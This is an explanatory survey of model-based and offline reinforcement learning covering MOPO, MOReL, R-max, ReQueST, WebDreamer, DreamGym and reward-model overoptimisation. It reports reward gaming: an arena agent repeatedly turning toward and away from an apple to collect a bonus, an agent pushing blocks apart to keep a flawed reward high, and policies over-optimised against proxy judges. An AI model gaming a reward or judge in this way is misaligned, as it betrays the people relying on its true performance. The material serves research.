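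A gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, as Yu and colleagues point out, whereas HALT rules this out. Kidambi and colleagues show what it can cost. Even with unlimited data from the same source and a perfect planner, the bound on the loss contains

2 Rmax / (1 − γ) × E[γᵀ]

where T is the number of steps before the best policy first does something unfamiliar. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, this term is 73 if T is 100 and 1.3 if T is 500.

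Both methods have results on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded robot-control data where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. The averages for the first three columns come from the scores that Yu and colleagues report:

| Data | Imitation | MBPO | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 35.8 | 9.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
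| Hopper, mixed | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 | 93.6 |
| Walker, medium | 6.6 | 12.7 | 17.8 | 77.8 |
| Average of 12 datasets | 25.1 | 23.5 | 36.7 | 64.4 |

MOPO beat MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets. The exception is Hopper with medium-expert data, where imitating the recorded actions scored 111.9 and MOPO scored 23.7. The theoretical guarantee that MOPO will do about as well as the recorded policy does not hold there, probably because the predicted standard deviation is not a true limit on the error. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance when the dataset contains it.

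MOReL and MOPO train their policies with different algorithms, and MOPO learns the reward function while MOReL assumes it is known. MOReL's higher average therefore does not prove that a threshold is better than a penalty.

Kidambi and colleagues also trained policies without the HALT state. These policies often matched earlier offline methods at first, but on three of four tasks their real returns could collapse after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. With HALT, learning was steadier, and the predicted return never rose far above the real one. HALT did not make up for poor data, however. On Ant, MOReL reached a return of 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with data from a random one.

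*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still calls MOReL the canonical method of this type. A newer variant, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ends an imagined trajectory when it enters an unfamiliar region and sets the reward to zero from then on. Zero is not always pessimistic. In the corridor, where each ordinary move has a reward of −1, stopping early can look better than continuing. The flagged move would also keep its predicted reward of +10, which is more than the 6.20 for walking to the goal.

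### Optimism about the unknown

R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, is optimistic about unfamiliar actions. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until the count reaches a set number, its model has the action lead to the maximum reward at every step from then on, a value of Rmax/(1 − γ). The agent therefore seeks out actions it has not tried enough times, unless reaching them would take too long to be worthwhile. Kidambi and colleagues cite R-max as an earlier method that divides states into known and unknown. MOReL makes a similar division but assigns a very low value to the unknown.

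If Rmax = 10 and one trial is enough for the agent to know a move, each of the two unrecorded moves in the corridor starts with a value of 100. From cell 2, the agent moves left, walks to cell 4, tries moving left there, and then goes to the goal. This takes seven moves and earns an undiscounted reward of 4, compared with 8 for going straight to the goal. After that, the agent knows every move and takes the best path in every episode.

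Whether optimism or pessimism is better depends on whether the agent can learn from a mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the +10 for moving left from cell 2 is true. The unfamiliar plan then gains 11 per episode, and otherwise it loses 8.91. Over 100 episodes, an agent that tries it once and then keeps the better plan expects to gain

0.1 × 11 × 100 − 0.9 × 8.91 = 102

An agent that has to commit to the unfamiliar plan for all 100 episodes expects to lose 692. The odds are the same as for the first agent, but this agent has to repeat a mistake in every episode instead of making it only once. Yu and colleagues similarly say that model errors in unfamiliar states can drive exploration and correction online, but do harm when the agent can't interact with the environment.

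Optimism is still a poor choice online if one trial could wreck the robot. The harm from pessimism online is harder to see, because an agent that avoids the unknown never collects the data that would show it was too cautious. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) continues the optimistic approach for sparse rewards that the agent has yet to find.

### When every network makes the same mistake

An ensemble can reveal an error only if its members disagree. In the corridor, several networks with different starting weights could all learn the shortcut based on distance from the middle. They would all predict +10 for moving left from cell 2, so their disagreement would be zero and no value of λ would penalise the move.

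Suppose each network's error has a variance of 1 and the errors of any two networks have a correlation of ρ. For K networks,

variance of the average prediction's error = ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

expected variance between the networks = 1 − ρ

Suppose four reward networks each have errors with mean zero and variance 1, and the errors of any two networks have correlation ρ. If the errors are independent, the networks' average prediction has an expected squared error of 0.25, and the expected sample variance across their predictions is 1. If ρ is 0.9, the expected squared error rises to 0.925 and the variance across predictions falls to 0.1, so the ensemble looks more certain while its average prediction is much worse. Adding networks can't reduce the expected squared error below ρ.

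Networks trained on the same data can share errors for many reasons. If the data lacks a move, every resampled copy lacks it too. All the networks learn from the same faulty labels, such as the mismatched positions that misled the planner on the Wall task. A loss that favours predicting zero for sparse rewards can also make them all miss the same reward. Buckman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in STEVE. They found no reliable way to estimate each target's bias, so the method's weights use only the variance.

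MOPO's main penalty uses the spread that each network predicts, although the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says such methods typically base the penalty on disagreement between networks. The predicted spread worked at least as well as disagreement on the jumping and ant tasks, but a network can predict a small spread even for a move absent from its training data.

Counting trials avoids the problem, since the count for moving left from cell 2 is zero whatever the networks predict. But an agent with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so it needs a learned measure of similarity, which can also have errors. When the agent can collect new data, doing so is a more dependable way to correct an error the networks share.

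### Which remedies catch a wrong reward

Most of these methods target errors in the transition model, and their effect on a wrong reward is often weaker:

| Remedy | Transition error | Error in the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data | Corrects it where the agent goes | Corrects overestimates, but may leave missed rewards |
| Replanning | Starts each plan from the real state | No effect on a false reward in a real state |
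| MBPO's short rollouts | Limits how far it accumulates | Keeps the reward model near real states, but leaves its errors there |
| STEVE | Reduces the weight of lengths where the models disagree | Does the same if the reward models disagree |
| MOPO | Penalises a large predicted spread | Includes the reward as one output among many |
| MOReL | Halts where the transition models disagree | Helps only if they also disagree about the next state |

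Even one-step rollouts can spread a false reward to other states, because a value function trained on them joins the steps together.

MOPO's theory assumes a known reward function, though Yu and colleagues note that it could treat the reward as an extra part of the next state. The implementation learns the reward and includes its predicted standard deviation in the uncertainty penalty. The simulated cheetah's state has 17 numbers, so the reward is one of 18 outputs. If every output starts with a standard deviation of 0.1, tripling the reward's raises the penalty by only 20%. A designer concerned about false rewards could penalize the reward's uncertainty separately, with its own weight.

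MOReL's detector would miss the false reward in the corridor, because its transition models could all correctly predict that moving left from cell 2 leads to cell 1. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a performance guarantee for a variant of MOReL that also learns the reward.

A penalty only lowers scores, so it can't restore a reward that the model has missed. Restoring it requires better training, such as the smoothing in DreamSmooth or, when the transition model distorts the event that earns the reward, Talvitie's training on imagined states. The ablations of MBPO, STEVE, MOPO and MOReL described here don't vary the reward model alone, so they give little direct evidence of how much each method protects against the reward model's errors.

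## What changes when the reward comes from human judgement or a language model?

Trying an overrated plan corrects the reward model only if the environment then returns the true reward, as it does in the corridor. Many tasks, such as buying what a user wants online or driving a car safely, provide no such reward. For these tasks, a person or a language model has to judge the outcome, and the reward model learns to predict that judgement.

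The error in a predicted reward now has two parts:

R̂ − R = (R̂ − J) + (J − R)

where R is what the outcome is really worth and J is the judge's score. More labels reduce the first part but not the second. Suppose the judge in the corridor watches a video in which cell 1 looks just like the goal, and gives +10 for moving left from cell 2. Each visit to cell 1 adds another +10 to the record, so fresh data makes the false reward harder to remove.

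Judges do have one advantage over the environment, which is that they can score trajectories that never happened.

### Asking a person about imagined trajectories

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) used this advantage for tasks where a bad plan could do damage. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* describes their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization).

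1. Train a transition model and a model of starting states on recorded behaviour.
2. Search for imagined trajectories that would be informative to label.
3. Ask a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Retrain the reward model, and return to step 2 until the person is satisfied with its predictions.
5. Plan with the two models in the real environment.

The reward model consists of four classifiers. To predict the reward for a step, it averages their probabilities for each label, multiplies each average by a fixed reward for that label, and adds the results. In one task, the rewards are 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. If the average probabilities are 70% neutral, 20% good and 10% unsafe, the predicted reward is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

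The search in step 2 produces four kinds of query:

- trajectories on which the four classifiers disagree most, because those labels are likely to change the model
- trajectories with the highest predicted reward, which may include behaviour that the model overrates
- trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, which add examples of unsafe states
- trajectories unlike any that the person has already labelled.

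Reward-maximising queries use the optimizer's curse by showing a person the overrated plans before the agent acts on them. In a navigation task, the first demonstrations led up and to the right towards a goal, and the reward model wrongly predicted high rewards beyond the goal too. The first reward-maximising queries therefore went to the far corner of the map. After the user labelled them neutral, later queries clustered inside the goal.

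Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on classifying handwritten digits, on the navigation task and on a top-down car racing game. They compared it with two methods that collect labels only on real trajectories, generated either by random actions or by planning with the current reward model. ReQueST's final performance was at least twice as good. In the navigation task, its reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap on the map. The other methods didn't learn about the trap at all, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

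The navigation result is weak evidence about realistic tasks. Reddy and colleagues built the task as a sanity check, with the agent starting far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. They also wrote the transition model by hand, and a query could place the agent anywhere on the map. When training and testing used the same starting states, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods on digits and navigation, and sometimes did worse. The racing game is better evidence. Its starting states were the same in training and testing, and ReQueST still did better than the other methods, mainly because they rarely collected examples of driving off the road.

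No people took part in these experiments. In navigation and racing, a program computed each label from the true reward function, so J always equalled R.

### Human labels in a three-dimensional arena

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent has to eat three apples in an arena, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a switch. In the "cliff edge" version, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off.

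Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena to provide data for the transition model. Labelling took only 10 hours. A contractor watched 50-frame clips generated by the transition model and drew a curve, called a reward sketch, under each one to rate every moment between −1 and 1. The first 500 clips came from random actions. Another 200 came from searching for clips with the highest or lowest predicted reward.

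The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, while an agent that moved at random ate one. A model-free agent trained on the environment's own reward ate all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned to stay away. ReQueST training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, all by contractors who slipped while exploring. Repeating the whole procedure without the contractors' unsafe runs in the data did not significantly change how safe the agent was.

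In a second version of the arena, the environment's reward depended on the distance between two red blocks, which made it less reliable than the contractors' ratings. The model-free agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode, and mostly ignored the apples. The contractors had given low ratings to moments near the blocks, and only the ReQueST agents trained on their sketches could do the task.

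The form of the judgement also mattered. With good, neutral and unsafe labels instead of sketches, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had very few examples of success.

But the sketches were based on closeness to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand beside one indefinitely. To prevent this, the researchers added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it should when the agent eats an apple and the apple disappears. The agent sometimes triggered the bonus by approaching an apple, turning sharply away, and then looking back to repeat the process. The incentive to do this was strong because a single bonus in the first 45 steps of a 100-step plan was worth more than a predicted reward of 1 at every step, which adds up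 to about 63 with the planner's discount factor of 0.99.

The reward model's error on held-out sketches correlated rather poorly with the agent's performance, so the researchers chose the model's settings by running agents in the actual arena. They acknowledge this would not be possible in a real-world task. This is a serious gap in a method meant to avoid running unsafe agents.

### WebDreamer

A language model can both predict the outcome of an action and judge it. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, an agent that carries out tasks on websites. WebDreamer plans because many actions there, such as submitting an order, cannot be undone.

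At each step, WebDreamer uses a language model to propose several actions, discard the irrelevant ones, and briefly describe how each remaining action would change the page. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then rates each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). WebDreamer averages several ratings per action and carries out the action with the highest average. Because the ratings measure progress on the whole task, they are closer to a value function than to the reward for one step.

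These were the success rates on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | No planning | GPT-4o predicts the page | Dreamer-7B predicts the page | Search on real pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 233 | 17.6% | 23.6% | 21.9% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 100 | 26.0% | 37.0% | 35.0% | not tested |
| Mind2Web-Live | 104 | 20.2% | 25.0% | 24.0% | not tested |

The last column shows results for an agent that tries actions on the real page and resets the site when it needs to go back, which is possible only on the benchmark's private copies of websites. It did slightly better than WebDreamer but took about four times as long.

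Dreamer-7B is a smaller model that Gu and colleagues trained on 3.1 million web interactions. Without this training, the same network scored 17.2% on VisualWebArena, no better than an agent that doesn't plan. GPT-4o was the judge in both cases, so the improvement came from better predictions of the page. None of the comparisons varies the judge alone. When GPT-4o rated the proposed actions directly, without any imagined outcome, the gain over no planning was small.

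The benchmarks check the final result independently of WebDreamer's ratings, but one of them also relies on judgement. Online-Mind2Web uses an automatic evaluator that matches human judgements 85% of the time. If it makes some of the same mistakes as GPT-4o, it will count them as successes. Mind2Web-Live instead checks that the agent completed certain key steps, and the gain there was smaller, about five tasks out of 104.

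WebDreamer worked best when it planned one step ahead, and its advantage shrank at two and three steps. Gu and colleagues attributed this mainly to imagined actions that the predicted page did not offer. In longer trajectories, the language model kept generating plausible actions whether or not they were available, until every plan looked somewhat correct and the ratings could no longer separate them. Wang and colleagues likewise found that errors in the task-relevant parts of the state did more harm when the search was deeper, even when the planner used the true reward.

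### DreamGym

Other systems use the language model's predictions to train the agent rather than to choose each action. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DreamGym, in which an agent practises against a language model that simulates the environment. This "experience model" receives the task, the history so far and similar recorded steps. It reasons in writing about the effects of the agent's action, then outputs the next state, as text, and a reward. The reward is 1 if the agent has just completed the task and 0 otherwise.

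Chen and colleagues trained the experience model on recorded steps with explanations added by another language model. The loss they give has one term for the explanation and one for the next state, but no separate term for the reward. The reward's accuracy therefore depends on how accurate the written reasoning is about whether the task is complete.

They trained three language models as agents with two algorithms, PPO and GRPO (a variant without a value function), and tested them in the real environments. Averaged over the six combinations, the success rates were as follows:

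| Environment | Trained in the real environment (80,000 steps) | Trained in DreamGym only | DreamGym, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 64.2% | 62.5% | 70.2% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 69.5% | 63.9% | 70.9% |
| WebArena (general web tasks) | 6.4% | 11.8% | 12.2% |

Chen and colleagues describe training in DreamGym alone as on par with real training on WebShop and ALFWorld. This is fair for WebShop, but on ALFWorld DreamGym did worse in all six combinations. A short period of real training afterwards made up the difference and usually more, which suggests that DreamGym is most useful as preparation for a real environment.

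The paper's text gives success rates above 30% on WebArena, but its table lists 9.1% to 14.5% for agents trained only in DreamGym. The table's figures are still higher than those for agents trained in the real environment, where training works badly because the environment is slow and hard to reset.

The real tests check the trained agents directly, but the rewards they trained on only indirectly. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate 100 synthetic trajectories for consistency, diversity, informativeness and hallucination. None of these criteria measures how often a predicted success would have been a real one. False rewards could also affect which tasks the agent practises. DreamGym generates new tasks from those where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, since these should be about the right difficulty. An inconsistent judge would produce the same mix of successes and failures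 on a task that is far too easy or too hard.

### Success judges in video world models

Robotics researchers have begun to use the same arrangement with video. The policies are usually vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. A world model generates video of the movements' predicted results, and a learned judge labels the video as a success or failure.

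*WoVR* uses a separate classifier to judge success, whereas *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) uses one model to predict both the frames and success. Its training data pair successful attempts with near misses, such as a gripper that closes just beside a cup. A near miss may differ from a success by only a few pixels, and a model trained mostly on clear successes and clear failures can easily misjudge it. *World-VLA-Loop* reports that training on both the video and the success label also made the predicted video follow the robot's actions more closely.

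*World-VLA-Loop* and *VLAW* (2026) alternate between improving the policy and improving the world model. The policy trains in the world model, and data from the updated policy then goes into the world model's next round of training. This fresh-data remedy suits a judge of success particularly well because somebody can check on the real robot whether a block is in the bin, which makes J − R measurable in a way that it isn't for a judgement of taste. *VLAW* reports consistent improvement on tasks with a lot of physical contact, though its evaluation covers only five categories of task.

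*WoVR* compared simulated and real success rates before any policy had trained against the judge. This comparison is still the most direct check of such a system against real outcomes.

### How much optimisation a judged reward can take

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a language model is optimised against a learned reward. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, and called these gold scores. They used the same model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained and validated smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons.

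They then optimised responses against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning with PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores fit

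best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy and on the method of optimisation. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it changes like this:

| Responses compared, n | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

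In this example, choosing from 60,000 responses gives a worse result than choosing from 10. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at n = 60,000, which is good evidence that it can predict results beyond the data used to choose it.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original policy. This had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their settings.

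The decline may come from rare large errors, or from responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain it, because a longer search still improves the true result when errors are of that kind, as in the example with 1,000 plans.

The experiment measures only the first part of the error, R̂ − J, because the gold model is correct by definition. Human judges make mistakes, and optimisation can exploit those too.

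It also covers only a single step, with one prompt, one response and one score. Best-of-n is random shooting with one-action plans, so it closely resembles planning, but three things change over many steps. The proxy scores imagined states, so its errors combine with the transition model's. A plan can also collect the same false reward repeatedly, as the apple-eating agent did with its bonus. An agent that replans, however, sees the real result of each action before choosing the next. The first two differences should make the decline start earlier and the third may delay it, so the fitted values of α and β can't be applied to a planner.

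*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in language models trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Correcting for response length, which this kind of training tends to inflate, did not solve the problem.

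The effect of adding more labelled comparisons is less well understood. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. A designer therefore can't calculate how many more comparisons would make a given amount of extra optimisation safe.

The closest measurement for planning over many steps comes from Tian and colleagues' Wall task, where success rose and then fell, although that task used no human or language-model judge.
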